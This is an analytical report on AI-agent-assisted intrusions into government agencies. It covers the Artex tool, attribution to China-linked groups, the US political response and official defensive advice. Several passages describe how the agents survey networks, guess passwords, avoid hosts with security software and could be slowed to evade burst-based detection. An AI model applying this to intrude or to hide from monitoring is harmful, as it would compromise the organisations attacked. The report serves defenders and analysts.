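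The FBI's alert about Artex seems to have changed in a similar way. On 13 November the FBI wrote that the ConnectWise attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 cloud tenants, but the text the Great Bend Post reprinted six days later refers to "attempted sign-ins". The FBI probably made the change, since a local news site had little reason to rewrite that one phrase. The Justice Department attached a note to its correction, but the reprint of the FBI's text has none, so anyone who had saved the first version could easily keep quoting it.

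"Enabled access" may have been ambiguous rather than wrong, because stolen credentials can give an attacker the means to enter a system even if the attacker never gets in. The figure of 2,250 tenants describes the campaign's reach. *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) quotes Microsoft's researchers on the rate of sign-in attempts, which was 2,900 a minute. At that rate, an attacker could try every tenant once in about 47 seconds without getting into any of them.

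*Storm-0940 Used ConnectWise Apps to Target 2,250 Microsoft 365 Tenants, Microsoft Says* (Windows Forum, 2026) notes that some headlines said a Chinese AI agent had "hacked" 2,250 tenants. *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks* (Arghire, 2026) gives a fairer summary, reporting that the hackers targeted hundreds of organizations and gained privileged access in some of them.

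The security company CrowdStrike reported that in another Artex campaign, a group with links to China, which it calls Vapor Panda, targeted more than 200 organizations. CrowdStrike confirmed activity after the initial break-in at nine of them, or less than 5%, according to The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026). The true share may be higher, because an outside company can't see inside every target's network, but a reader who took 200 as the number of victims could be wrong by a factor of twenty. The nine confirmed cases still mattered, since the group's successes included extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries.

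Among the government cases of late 2026, the NEXCOL breach is the best established because Canadian ministers confirmed a data theft. The Agriculture Department's phrase "cyber threat" is less definite.

### Whether AI did any of the work

An intrusion counts as AI-assisted if AI did even one stage of the work. According to Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026), hackers use Artex to speed up work they were already doing, such as surveying networks, attacking passwords and exploiting flaws in websites. Evidence that they used it on a particular victim therefore doesn't show that they would have failed without it.

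Investigators often start with traces of a known tool. Artex runs ordinary penetration-testing programs, which sometimes send requests with recognizable features. But a human tester can run the same programs without Artex, so a trace may identify only the program. Attackers can also change the features defenders look for, including the internet address the requests seem to come from.

Microsoft considers behavior a better sign. Greig's (2026) news story about the company's findings describes what defenders should look for. Artex sends many different kinds of request in a short time, usually from one source. When a request fails, it tries a variation or moves to the next stage at machine speed. By default it does nothing to hide this activity.

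High speed rules out a person typing each command, but not a script, which is a list of commands that someone wrote beforehand. A hacker may spend a week preparing a script that then tries 10,000 passwords in a few minutes. The log would show a burst of activity much like one from an AI agent.

How the software handles unexpected errors is more informative. If a website rejects a request because a date is in the wrong format, an AI agent can read the error message and send a corrected date a second later. A script can do so only if its author anticipated that error. One quick correction might come from a well-written script, but dozens of corrections to unrelated errors, each made within seconds, would be hard to explain without a language model. Investigators need records of both the attacker's requests and the website's responses to see this pattern, and many systems keep only a short line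 for each request.

The difference between weak and strong evidence can be put in numbers. Let $A$ mean that an AI agent ran the attack, $S$ that an ordinary script did, and $E$ be something the investigators observe. Then

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(S \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(S)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid S)}.$$

An observation helps investigators tell an AI agent from a script only if one is more likely to produce it than the other. Suppose they initially think a script is three times as likely as an agent, which puts the chance of AI at 25%. They then find bursts of rapid requests. If 90% of agent attacks and 60% of scripted attacks produce such bursts, the chance of AI rises only to 33%. If they also find many quick corrections to unexpected errors, which 80% of agent attacks and 5% of scripted attacks would show, it rises to about 89%. These percentages are invented, and the calculation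 assumes that the two signs are independent within each kind of attack. Real investigators rarely know such rates, so they should be wary of giving a precise probability.

The attackers' own records can provide much stronger evidence. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that in the Vapor Panda case, CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the AI agents' work from a control server that the attackers had intermittently left exposed. The server also exposed the attackers' tools and files on their targets. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) could report that the group had connected Artex to DeepSeek and another commercial model, details that ordinary network logs would seldom reveal.

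Those records also indicate how the work was divided. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) describes a human operator directing agents that shared what they learned, switched to another path when blocked and avoided machines with security software. In one intrusion, the agents used about 1.4 billion input tokens for planning alone. A password-guessing script uses no tokens, so using this many is good evidence that a model was doing the planning, though it doesn't show how good the planning was.

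Transcripts have weaknesses too. A language model's output may describe a success that never happened, so investigators need to compare the transcript with the victim's logs. The records on one server may cover only part of a campaign. The public also has to trust the company that found the records, and neither CrowdStrike's report nor the news story that relayed it cited confirmation from a government or a victim. Even so, these transcripts are the best public evidence of AI use in any of the campaigns that involved Artex.

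Evidence against AI use is harder to find, because a patient operator could make the agents wait an hour between requests. That would remove the bursts and much of the advantage of using agents, but spies might accept the delay to stay hidden. Speed alone therefore doesn't show whether an intruder used AI.

Outsiders can't apply these tests to the breaches of U.S. agencies, because investigators have published neither logs nor transcripts. The FBI's Artex alert doesn't help, because it did not publicly connect the tool to those breaches, according to Pavithran in *US agency breaches raise alarm*. The claim that AI was involved could well be true, since officials may have evidence they can't release, but outsiders can't yet check it. Canada's statement about its own networks was more tentative, but it at least came from a named office.

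### Who directed the attack

Investigators may identify a server, then the person who rented it, that person's employer, and finally a government that gave the employer its orders. Attribution can stop at any of these points, and each step usually needs more evidence than the one before. The phrase "tied to China" could describe anyone from a freelance criminal to an army officer.

The New York Times reported on 4 December that hackers tied to China were "most likely responsible" for several of the intrusions, according to the opening lines quoted in Political Wire's *China Hacked Several U.S. Agencies* (2026). Political Wire's headline omitted "most likely" and named China itself rather than hackers tied to it.

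Officials called the hackers China-affiliated but did not say whether they worked for the Ministry of State Security, the People's Liberation Army or a private contractor, according to YAC News' *China-linked hackers suspected of using AI to breach CIA, FBI* (2026). In August, the Justice Department had said that a contractor in Nanjing ran hacking platforms for both the ministry and the military. Even if investigators traced an attack to such a company, they might not know which customer had ordered it.

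When the breach of the intelligence system became public on 24 November, it was not clear who was responsible, according to the Associated Press' *An Unclassified CIA System Was Breached in a Cyberattack, AP Source Says* (2026). Ten days later, officials were "quite confident" about who had breached it, and they thought China-linked hackers had probably attacked the FBI's crime database and the Agriculture Department. YAC News reports that they cited the use of Artex, other forensic details and the choice of targets as evidence.

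#### The tool

Artex is weak evidence of who carried out an attack because Microsoft has named six groups that use it. Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon are Chinese state-backed groups, and Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet are North Korean. Microsoft considers Storm-0940, the group behind the ConnectWise attack, aligned with the Chinese government. The sixth, Storm-3358, is after money. It began using Artex against financial companies in October, according to Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026).

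Microsoft describes three of the six groups as serving or favoring the Chinese state, but YAC News counts the same findings as two Chinese state groups, two North Korean state groups and two criminal gangs. YAC News probably classed Storm-0940 as criminal. Microsoft gives a "Storm" number to groups it has not yet fully identified, whatever their motive, so the name does not show that a group is criminal.

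Three of the six groups that Microsoft named as Artex users are Chinese, but that doesn't mean there is a 50% chance that China was behind a given attack. Microsoft chose which groups to name, and some may use Artex far more than others. Thousands of copies of the code are also in circulation, so most of its users may not belong to any named group. Inquisitr relays the New York Post's view that the use of Artex in all three attacks was "a major sign" of Chinese involvement. That would be reasonable if mostly Chinese groups used the tool. But by December several of the main suspects had it, and an attacker who wanted to look Chinese could have chosen it for that reason.

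The language model connected to Artex is no better a guide to who was behind an attack, because many kinds of attackers choose DeepSeek for its low price and few guardrails. CrowdStrike tied the 200-target campaign to a Chinese group, Vapor Panda. It appears to have attributed the attacks on South Korean finance to an "unknown threat actor", judging by the URL of a report that Greig links to. The attackers used the same tool in both cases, so CrowdStrike must have had other evidence against Vapor Panda.

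Group names can also make the evidence look broader than it is, because security companies invent their own. Vapor Panda and Storm-0940 may be two names for the same hackers. Both have been active since 2021 and used Artex in October. That isn't enough to conclude that they are the same group, but a count of Chinese groups that use Artex could include one group twice.

#### The other forensic details

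The forensic evidence may be the strongest part of the case, but the public knows least about it. It might include a server from an earlier Chinese operation, or malware that only one group is known to have. Either would narrow down the suspects much more than a free program would.

SpyCloud, a security company in Texas, examined a server that the hackers appeared to be renting and found that the activity matched working hours in China, YAC News reports. This makes a team working normal days in Washington or Moscow less likely, but it is much less helpful for distinguishing China from nearby countries. North Korea is one hour ahead of Beijing, and Cambodia, where one of the criminal gangs using Artex is based, is one hour behind.

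Teams working from nine to six local time in Pyongyang and Phnom Penh would each share eight of their nine hours with a team on the same schedule in Beijing. Other places, including Singapore, Taiwan and Western Australia, keep the same time as Beijing all year. With several weeks of records, analysts might detect a one-hour difference, but some offices open earlier than others. A pause during China's National Day holiday in the first week of October would be stronger evidence of a team in China, if the hackers were active before and after it.

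AI agents can work all night, so the hours of the attack traffic may not show when their operator was awake. The useful times are those when a person signed in to the control page or set a new goal. SpyCloud may have had such records. If it had only the traffic, the clear daily pattern would be somewhat surprising for an automated tool and might mean that people were supervising it closely. Hackers can also schedule their work to imitate another country's office day, which is easy to do but harder to keep up for months without a slip.

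#### The choice of targets

An intelligence system and a national police database are obvious targets for spies. Dakota Cary, who studies Chinese hacking at the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, says China's security services keep long target lists that include well-defended agencies. Constantin quotes Cary as saying that when a better tool appears, these services are "often some of the first hackers to deploy it". This habit fits the three cases, but Cary wasn't presenting evidence from any of them.

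Other governments would want the same intelligence. Criminals could use police records, and thieves would have at least as much reason as spies to target a system that pays farmers. The three targets are stronger evidence of a state's involvement if a single group chose them all, but investigators first have to establish by other means that one did. The agents may also have found these agencies exposed, without anyone having chosen them in particular.

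The officials said that so many break-ins at once were unusual for Chinese hackers. This could count against their conclusion, because behavior that departs from a suspect's usual pattern is ordinarily a reason to consider other suspects. The officials attribute the difference to AI, and they may be right, but outsiders can't check that explanation.

If the intruders were spies, China would be a reasonable first suspect even without Artex. AsiaOne reports that, according to CrowdStrike in June, hackers affiliated with China had posed the biggest espionage threat to technology companies over the previous year. The published evidence adds only a little to that suspicion, so the officials' greater confidence about the intelligence system must depend mainly on forensic details they have not released.

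### China's denial and the absence of a formal U.S. attribution

The Chinese embassy in Washington denied the allegations. YAC News reports that its spokesman, Liu Chang, accused others of using cybersecurity to "smear" China and called for global rules on AI and cyberspace in a statement to the New York Times. Pavithran also quotes Liu as condemning "politically motivated disinformation". The denial is weak evidence of innocence because Beijing routinely rejects such accusations and would probably do so whether or not its hackers were responsible.

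The embassy used similar language in August about the QTFY case. The Justice Department's correction gave the embassy a fair reason to complain that American officials had overstated what they knew. But the correction did not clear the hackers, because the affidavit still alleged specific intrusions at named institutions.

No U.S. agency has publicly attributed the three breaches to China. All three attributions come from unnamed officials who spoke to the newspaper. A formal attribution would normally identify a group or organization, state how confident the government was and carry an agency's name. A public record also makes errors easier to find. In the QTFY case, reporters could compare the press release with a sworn affidavit, and the department had to correct the difference within two days. If the unnamed officials have made a similar mistake, no public document would reveal it.

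Governments sometimes delay attribution for good reasons. Publishing the evidence can show hackers which of their servers investigators are watching, and a formal accusation creates pressure to respond. The lack of a formal accusation is therefore only slight evidence that the officials doubt their own conclusion. Microsoft's public findings can't substitute for one because, as Pavithran points out, they don't establish that the China-aligned group Microsoft studied carried out the government breaches.

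### Whether Canada has named anyone

As of 2 December, Canada had not publicly named a country, group or person as responsible for the NEXCOL theft. The Cyber Centre's October account of Storm-0940 was about a different campaign.

The American officials' claims about China, as YAC News relays them, concern only the U.S. systems. Attackers may have used AI in both countries during the same weeks, but so many groups use these tools that the overlap is not enough to attribute the Canadian theft to the same hackers.

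## How the White House and intelligence chiefs responded

President Trump and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, were the most senior Americans to discuss the breaches in public, and both played them down. Trump also replaced the national cyber director that week and temporarily gave Clayton the job, though the November outages and the Senate's calendar explain that change better than the breaches do. As of 6 December, there was no public sign of sanctions, criminal charges or a diplomatic protest over the break-ins at the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department.

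### The removal of the cyber director

The national cyber director advises the president on cybersecurity and coordinates policy across federal agencies. Sean Cairncross held the post until Thursday 19 November, when the news site Axios reported that he was leaving. *Trump replaces cyber chief after week of Tech Chaos* (Hanson, 2026) collects conflicting accounts of his departure. Two sources called it amicable. Two White House officials said that Stephen Miller, Trump's chief of staff, had pushed Cairncross out, and one of them said he "lacked the strong cyber credentials" for the job. A source close to the White House told a Fox Business reporter that Trump had fired him. Reuters' *Trump ousts cyber director after tech outages spark criticism* (2026) attributes the same claim to "a person close to the White House", who may be the same source.

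The outages in November may have triggered Cairncross's departure that month, as the Reuters headline implies. Two sources gave Axios another reason: the White House wanted the Senate to confirm a successor before Democrats took control of it in January. Cairncross had no formal cybersecurity experience before Trump nominated him, according to Sabin (2026), in *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment*, but that had been true since early 2025, so it doesn't explain why he left in November.

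The breaches are a less likely cause of Cairncross's removal. Nextgov reported the Agriculture Department's trouble on the day he left, and CNN reported the attack on the FBI's crime database the next day. The White House may have known of both earlier, but none of the officials who explained the removal mentioned them.

Matishak (2026) reports in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, became acting director. She held that job for only a few days.

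### Trump's remarks on the FBI breach

Until Saturday 21 November, the public knew of the FBI breach only through unnamed sources, such as the one cited in the Associated Press' *FBI investigating apparent hack of its key national criminal justice database* (2026). Trump was the first official to discuss it on the record. He told Fox News that the breach was "not good", but added that "maybe we will learn things that we would've never learned otherwise". Starks (2026) notes in *Patel mum on FBI crime info database hack, citing ongoing investigation* that Trump often plays down cyberattacks on the United States.

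Trump hoped to learn about "all the voter fraud that took place", according to Political Wire's *Trump Spins the Latest FBI Database Hack* (2026). *Trump says FBI hack might expose Russia "hoax"* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports a similar remark about the "hoax", Trump's word for the investigation of his 2016 campaign's links to Russia. A police database of warrants and stolen cars is unlikely to contain evidence on either subject. Two days later, *Trump acknowledges FBI crime database hack as scope remains unclear* (DiMolfetta, 2026) gave no firmer account of what the hackers had reached.

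The public could learn something from the hack only if the hackers published what they took. Criminals who want a ransom or attention sometimes do that, but a foreign intelligence service would normally keep the files to itself. Trump's remarks therefore fit a criminal leak better than the Chinese espionage that unnamed officials later described. However, the remarks are poor evidence of what he knew, because he was speaking without preparation and had only recently heard about the breach.

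### Clayton's interviews and new job

Clayton appeared on three television news programs on Sunday 22 November, mostly to calm people about the outages. When pressed on ABC about the FBI breach, he said that cyber incidents had long been part of American life. He said of the bureau, "they have an incident. They're dealing with it in the ordinary course", according to The Straits Times' reprint of the New York Times story. But Isenstadt and Curi (2026) write in *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* that Clayton declined on ABC to discuss the reported attacks on the FBI and the Agriculture Department. Both accounts can be true if he acknowledged the FBI incident but refused to give details.

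On the same program Clayton said that the outages were neither coordinated nor the work of a foreign state. That statement did not cover the breaches, so it does not conflict with the later claim that China-linked hackers were probably behind them. He also said on Fox that AI was giving malicious actors more powerful tools and that critical infrastructure would need upgrades.

That evening Axios reported that Clayton would serve as acting national cyber director. According to *Kirsten Davies to become national cyber director nominee* (Starks, 2026), Trump had decided to nominate Davies for the permanent position, and a nominee can't also serve as acting director. Davies stayed in the office as a senior adviser. Clayton was already running the intelligence community and coordinating the administration's AI policy as head of its Super Intelligence Force.

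A White House official told Isenstadt and Curi that Clayton had already worked closely with the cyber office and the National Security Agency in his AI role. That experience could have made the handover easier. But a former CISA official told Sabin that the change could give Clayton more influence over federal cybersecurity and concentrate authority in the White House. A senior administration official replied that Clayton meant to stay only until the Senate confirmed Davies.

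Clayton, who now coordinates cyber policy, had an interest in how serious the breach of the open-source intelligence system appeared, because his office shares that system with the CIA. That breach became public two days after the interviews, and it is unclear whether he knew of it when he gave them. Even if he did, his "ordinary course" remark came in an answer about the FBI, and he may have had security reasons not to mention the other system.

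### Whether the breaches were ordinary

The New York Times agreed with Clayton that breaches of federal agencies are not uncommon. It also reported "heightened concern among current and former US intelligence officials" because several agencies had detected intrusions within a short time.

How unusual the cluster was depends on how often such breaches normally come to light. If they do so independently, at an average of $N$ a year and $\lambda$ in any eight days, the expected number of times a year that at least two more follow one breach within eight days is

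$$N\left(1 - e^{-\lambda}(1+\lambda)\right).$$

Five federal breaches came to light between August and October: those at ATF, the Pentagon, the FBI's job site, the bankruptcy courts' notice center and the Department of Homeland Security. At that pace, $N$ is about 20, $\lambda$ is about 0.43, and a cluster like November's should happen more than once a year. At four breaches a year, it should happen about once in 70 years.

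Clayton therefore has a good case if the autumn's pace was normal, but the intelligence officials have a better one if the pace had risen. Nobody has published a count covering a long enough period to settle this. A count also treats every breach alike, though intruders in a national police database can do far more harm than a leak of office phone numbers. "In the ordinary course" may also have meant only that the FBI was following its usual procedures, which would be little evidence of how much damage the hackers had done.

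FBI Director Kash Patel offered a more favorable statistic at a news conference on 24 November. Starks quotes him as saying that intrusions were "down 36% based on FBI caseload" under Trump compared with the Biden years. The FBI's caseload can fall without a drop in intrusions if fewer victims call the bureau or agents move to other duties. Most of the security firms that Reuters surveyed reported more incidents in October. The firms were describing one month and Patel was comparing two presidencies, so the claims don't strictly conflict, but his figure is weak evidence that attacks had declined that autumn.

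### CISA's staff and leadership

CISA, which defends civilian federal networks, had lost more than 1,000 people, about a third of its workforce, since Trump returned to office, according to *Palantir exec nominated to lead CISA; lame-duck Senate vote is uncertain* (Matishak and Smalley, 2026). That article reports budget cuts of "billions", while *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses* (Matishak, 2026) reports "millions". "Millions" is more plausible, since CISA's entire budget had been about $3 billion a year.

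The cuts followed years of Republican complaints about CISA's work against election disinformation. Trump was also angry that the agency had helped debunk his claims about the 2020 election.

The Senate had not confirmed a CISA director in Trump's second term. One nominee, Sean Plankey, withdrew after months of waiting, and Nick Andersen had been acting director since February. On 9 November Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the chief information security officer of Palantir, a data-analysis company that does a lot of government work.

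At his confirmation hearing on 19 November, LoSapio compared CISA to the 911 emergency line and promised senators a "gap analysis" of what the agency lacked. According to Geller, he avoided questions about the agency's budget, staffing and priorities (*Trump's CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*, 2026). The hearing was brief, and its agenda also included candidates for the Postal Service's board and for head of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Nominations*, 2026).

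LoSapio also denied that a mob had attacked the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Senators Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, then planned to place holds on the nomination, according to *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump’s CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A hold is a senator's objection that slows a vote. The holds could delay the decision until the new year, when LoSapio would need Democratic support.

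Democratic senators had other objections. Richard Blumenthal told Sabin that LoSapio lacked the independence the job requires, and Elissa Slotkin said the nominee had failed to explain why CISA needed more resources. A CISA spokesperson defended LoSapio's technical expertise and experience.

Little direct evidence shows that the cuts or vacancies worsened the response to the breaches. YAC News reports that lawmakers of both parties had asked whether federal networks were more exposed, but no official inquiry had linked any of the intrusions to the changes. The intelligence system was probably outside CISA's authority anyway. A shortage of responders could have mattered more at the Agriculture Department, though nobody has reported that CISA's help arrived late there. An auditor could test whether the cuts mattered by comparing how long agencies waited for help before and after them.

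Former officials mostly criticized the administration's communication and leadership. One former CISA official told Sabin the outages had shown that the administration was weak at talking to the public about cybersecurity. A former senior cyber official said constant turnover had left the country with "no cyber leadership team in place". That is an exaggeration, since Andersen had run CISA for nine months as acting head, but an acting head may find it harder to win funding or commit the agency to long-term plans. The White House replied that cybersecurity was a top national security priority, citing the Super Intelligence Force and Davies' nomination.

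CISA was also rebuilding its staff. According to Andersen, about 400 candidates were in the hiring or security clearance process, and the agency planned at least 600 more hires. Together they would roughly replace the people who had left. New staff would need time to learn the networks, though, and those still waiting for clearance could not have helped much in November.

### What agencies disclosed, and what Congress learned

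The Agriculture Department confirmed on the record that there was a cyber threat. The CIA declined to comment, and the FBI did not respond to Greig's questions about the crime database.

Patel said a little more at the 24 November news conference. Asked who was behind the hack and what they had obtained, he said "the matter is ongoing" and that the FBI was working with other agencies. Because the bureau's director acknowledged the matter publicly, YAC News' later statement that the FBI had said nothing publicly is true only of written announcements. Patel promised to make all the information public, either through the Justice Department or "through our engagements on Capitol Hill", but gave no date.

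Federal law requires an agency to notify Congress within seven days of concluding that it has suffered a "major incident". YAC News reports that the FBI did so in March over a breach of a different system, which held phone surveillance data and personal information about people under investigation. By 6 December, the FBI had not publicly called the crime database intrusion a major incident. Agencies can send these notices to committees privately, so some members of Congress may have known much more than the public.

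Members of Congress mostly asked about other matters in public. Clayton testified to the House Homeland Security Committee about the outages on 18 November, two days before CNN reported the FBI breach. By 6 December, no member had published a letter or announced a hearing about the three intrusions. That could change in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers and their committee chairs gain subpoena power.

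Canada's foreign minister named the breached export-permit system five days after officials discovered the intrusion and gave a count of affected documents the next day. Seventeen days after the reported attack on the American crime database, the FBI had not published a comparable count.

### The absence of public penalties

Constantin reports that unnamed officials suspected China-linked hackers, but the government took no public action against anyone. CISA and the FBI issued technical notices for defenders. Coverage of the breaches mentions no new presidential order or binding directive in response, though agencies may have given internal instructions.

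Two weeks is a short time for a criminal case. In the QTFY case, the Justice Department seized domains almost two years after some of the group's intrusions. Prosecutors need evidence they can show a court, and officials must name a target to impose sanctions.

The government can sometimes move faster. It seized North Korean hacking infrastructure and $1.2 billion in cryptocurrency that had been stolen from Binance only in October, CyberScoop reported. Investigators can trace stolen cryptocurrency and ask a court to let them seize it, but they can't take back copied files. A quick public response to the November breaches would more likely have been a diplomatic protest or a formal accusation, and either would have required officials to put their names to a judgment about China that they had so far given only anonymously.

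## What organizations are told to do against faster attacks

CISA, the FBI, Canada's Cyber Centre and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice on AI-assisted intrusions between late October and early December 2026, most of it repeating measures recommended before the attackers' AI tools existed.

CISA dated its alert 30 November and emailed it to subscribers the next morning. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security contributed to the alert and had already published a similar list in its October bulletin, *Agentic artificial intelligence is accelerating cyber attacks* (2026). Britain's NCSC published its own alert, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, on 24 November. CISA refers its readers to the other agencies' notices, so the agencies' agreement partly reflects shared work and is weaker evidence than separate conclusions would be.

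On 30 November the FBI began Countershift, a 90-day campaign that pairs each of six changes in how attackers work with a defensive action, according to *FBI Countershift runs 90 days across all 55 field offices* (Constantin, 2026). The bureau's public notice of 5 December gives its advice in more technical detail.

The NCSC wrote that good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). That is believable, given CISA's similar view that the attackers' techniques are old. But the victims could have read much the same advice years ago, so how each measure fails is as important as what it does.

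### Keeping attackers out

Defenders start by reducing what outsiders can reach from the internet. This hinders an attack at its earliest stage, when agents survey a target's machines. CISA accepts that some systems must stay online and asks for extra protection for them.

The usual failure is an incomplete inventory. For example, a sales office sets up a website for one product launch, the person who ran it leaves, and nobody in IT knows the site exists. In its December notice, the FBI asks organizations to list supplier portals, the servers behind mobile apps, old services and applications that individual business units created. It also asks them to block access from the open internet to the control pages for cloud services, backups and network equipment.

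Patching stops attackers from using a published flaw to get in or to gain more control once inside, but it doesn't protect against a stolen password or a zero-day. Few organizations can install every patch at once, so CISA recommends starting with the highest-risk flaws. If a patch has to wait, the agency suggests considering whether to remove the system.

The FBI tells defenders to look for weaknesses on a path to critical systems instead of simply working down "generic severity lists". Suppose an isolated test machine has a severe flaw, and a supplier portal has a moderate one but stores a password that opens the payroll system. A severity list puts the test machine first, while the FBI's method puts the portal first, as an attacker would. That method is better for organizations that know how their systems connect. Many don't, and a severity list at least gives a small IT staff somewhere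 to start.

The agencies' advice also differs on speed. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC urged organizations on 1 December to patch within hours, after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built. Countershift's third action is to check updates before installing them, because an update may itself be harmful. An organization can do both by trying each patch on a few machines for an hour or two, provided someone is on duty to watch them. This would also catch some of the patches that cause outages.

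Login methods that resist phishing keep attackers from signing in with stolen passwords. A phishing message leads someone to a fake sign-in page. If the person types a password and a six-digit code there, the attacker can enter both on the real site within seconds. A security key or passkey (a digital key stored on a device) works only with the real site's address, so the attacker gets nothing useful from the fake page. These methods also defeat password guessing, no matter how fast the attacker guesses.

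Stronger login methods often fail because an older way in stays open, such as a mail program that accepts a password alone. CISA wants organizations to eliminate these old methods. Software that signs in to other software is harder to protect because it can't tap a security key, so it uses stored passwords or access keys. Countershift's second action is to know what each of these keys can reach and how to shut it off. In its notice, the FBI also recommends replacing permanent keys with short-lived ones that allow only specific tasks. A key that expires after an hour is useless to someone who finds it in an old file, but an agent that steals it from a running system may use it immediately.

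### Limiting what an intruder can do

Limiting each account's permissions slows intruders who have broken in and are trying to gain privileged access. Accounts tend to accumulate permissions as people change jobs. An employee who moves from payroll to purchasing, for example, may keep the payroll access because nobody is assigned to remove it. The Cyber Centre also asks organizations to review the access they have given to outside companies and shared cloud applications. The intruders in the ConnectWise attack relied on such access.

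Dividing a network puts barriers between its parts, which slows an intruder trying to get from, say, a receptionist's computer to the payroll server. Over the years, though, staff open gaps in the barriers for good reasons and forget to close them. An administrator account that works on both sides of a barrier can defeat it altogether. The Cyber Centre adds that organizations should keep tested backups offline or otherwise protected. Backups make recovery possible if attackers destroy or lock the originals, though they don't stop an intrusion.

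Logs help defenders notice an attack and later work out what the intruder took, but they don't stop the attacker. CISA recommends sending copies to a separate, protected system, because an intruder with privileged access could erase logs kept on the machine under attack. Some organizations never turn on detailed logging, or delete the logs after a month to save storage. The intruders in the Pentagon's personnel records had access for about nine months, so one month of logs would have covered only about a ninth of that time. CISA also wants staff to practice preserving disks and memory, since a hasty restart can destroy evidence.

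Defenders also have to watch for signs of automation, such as the bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic that CISA lists. Bursts are most useful for detection while agents are exploring, and outgoing traffic may reveal a theft in progress. This monitoring works for now because attackers' frameworks are noisy, but the NCSC warns that future ones may be quieter.

The FBI also published 102 internet addresses linked to attacks, according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026). The FBI advises organizations to investigate an address before blocking it, because cloud companies reassign addresses and an innocent customer may now be using it. The list is probably more useful for searching old logs than for stopping new attacks.

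### A three-hour attack

The last measure is to rehearse the response. CISA advises organizations to name people who may carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions". Containment means cutting off an intruder's access, for example by suspending an account or disconnecting a machine. The Cyber Centre wants organizations to decide in advance who can isolate an account, application, network or service, and to practice for incidents that unfold within hours.

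Take an intruder who needs three hours to go from choosing a target to privileged access, as Microsoft reported in some cases. Defenders stop the intruder in time if

$$t_{\text{alert}} + t_{\text{review}} + t_{\text{decision}} + t_{\text{shutdown}} < 180 \text{ minutes}.$$

$t_{\text{alert}}$ is the time from the start of the attack to the first alert. The times below are illustrative, not measurements from any incident.

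| Step | Nobody named in advance | Decision-maker named in advance | Automatic containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert appears | 60 min | 60 min | 60 min |
| Analyst reviews it | 40 min | 40 min | Afterwards |
| Someone decides to shut the system down | 90 min | 10 min | Decided in advance |
| Shutdown | 20 min | 20 min | 1 min |
| **System is offline after** | **210 min** | **130 min** | **61 min** |

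In the first case, the analyst calls a manager at 2 a.m. The manager doubts that the decision is hers and calls a director, who wants to talk to a lawyer. By the time they shut the system down, the intruder has controlled it for half an hour. In the second case, with the same equipment and an analyst who works no faster, one phone call is enough to get the system shut down with 50 minutes to spare.

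Responding half an hour late may still help, because the intruder may need more time to find and copy valuable data. But an intruder with privileged access may have created other accounts by then, so shutting down one system may no longer be enough.

Naming a decision-maker shortens only one of the four steps. If the alert appears after two hours instead of one, even the organization with a named person finishes at 190 minutes, ten minutes too late. The person also needs a deputy for nights and holidays, and some assurance of protection if they make a mistake. A manager who expects to lose her job over a needless outage will hesitate, even if the written plan authorizes her to act.

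### Automating the defense

The official notices differ most on automatic containment. The FBI says in its December notice that organizations should configure core actions, such as revoking stolen credentials and isolating affected systems, to "execute automatically", with staff reviewing the activity afterwards. Of the three methods, only automatic containment would be fast enough if the attack in the example took 90 minutes instead of three hours.

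CISA and the Cyber Centre put more weight on people with the authority to act. Countershift falls somewhere in between. Brett Leatherman, head of the FBI's cyber division, said organizations should decide which protections can take effect automatically and who can approve a response that might interrupt an essential service. The FBI's advice of 5 December is stronger because it covers isolating affected systems in general.

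British officials have been more skeptical. In September, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders can't use AI the way attackers do. He cited security researcher Halvar Flake's saying that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. An attacker mainly needs to know whether a method works, but a defender who wants to disconnect a payment system also has to persuade the people who depend on it.

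According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), Chismon expected AI-enabled attacks to grow as automated defenses struggled to keep up. He considered AI systems that run the defense themselves too immature to rely on. An organization could reasonably share this doubt and still follow the FBI's advice, because a fixed rule can suspend an account after a clear warning sign without any AI.

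Even a fixed rule will sometimes act on a false alarm. Suppose an agency faces two real attacks a year and its detector catches both, but it also raises a false alarm every five days. That makes 73 false alarms a year, so about 97% of the automatic responses would be mistakes. If each one suspends a single employee's account for 20 minutes, the agency loses about 24 hours of one person's access in a year, which is a small price. If each one takes a public benefits website offline for four hours, the public loses 292 hours of service, or about 12 days. (These numbers are invented too, but real attacks are rare enough that false alarms can easily outnumber them.)

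An attacker might also trigger automatic containment on purpose. Someone who wants to shut down a hospital's booking system, for example, might only need to make it look as though it had been breached. Most of Storm-0940's sign-in attempts met account lockouts, an old form of automatic containment, which may also have shut out some of the accounts' real owners.

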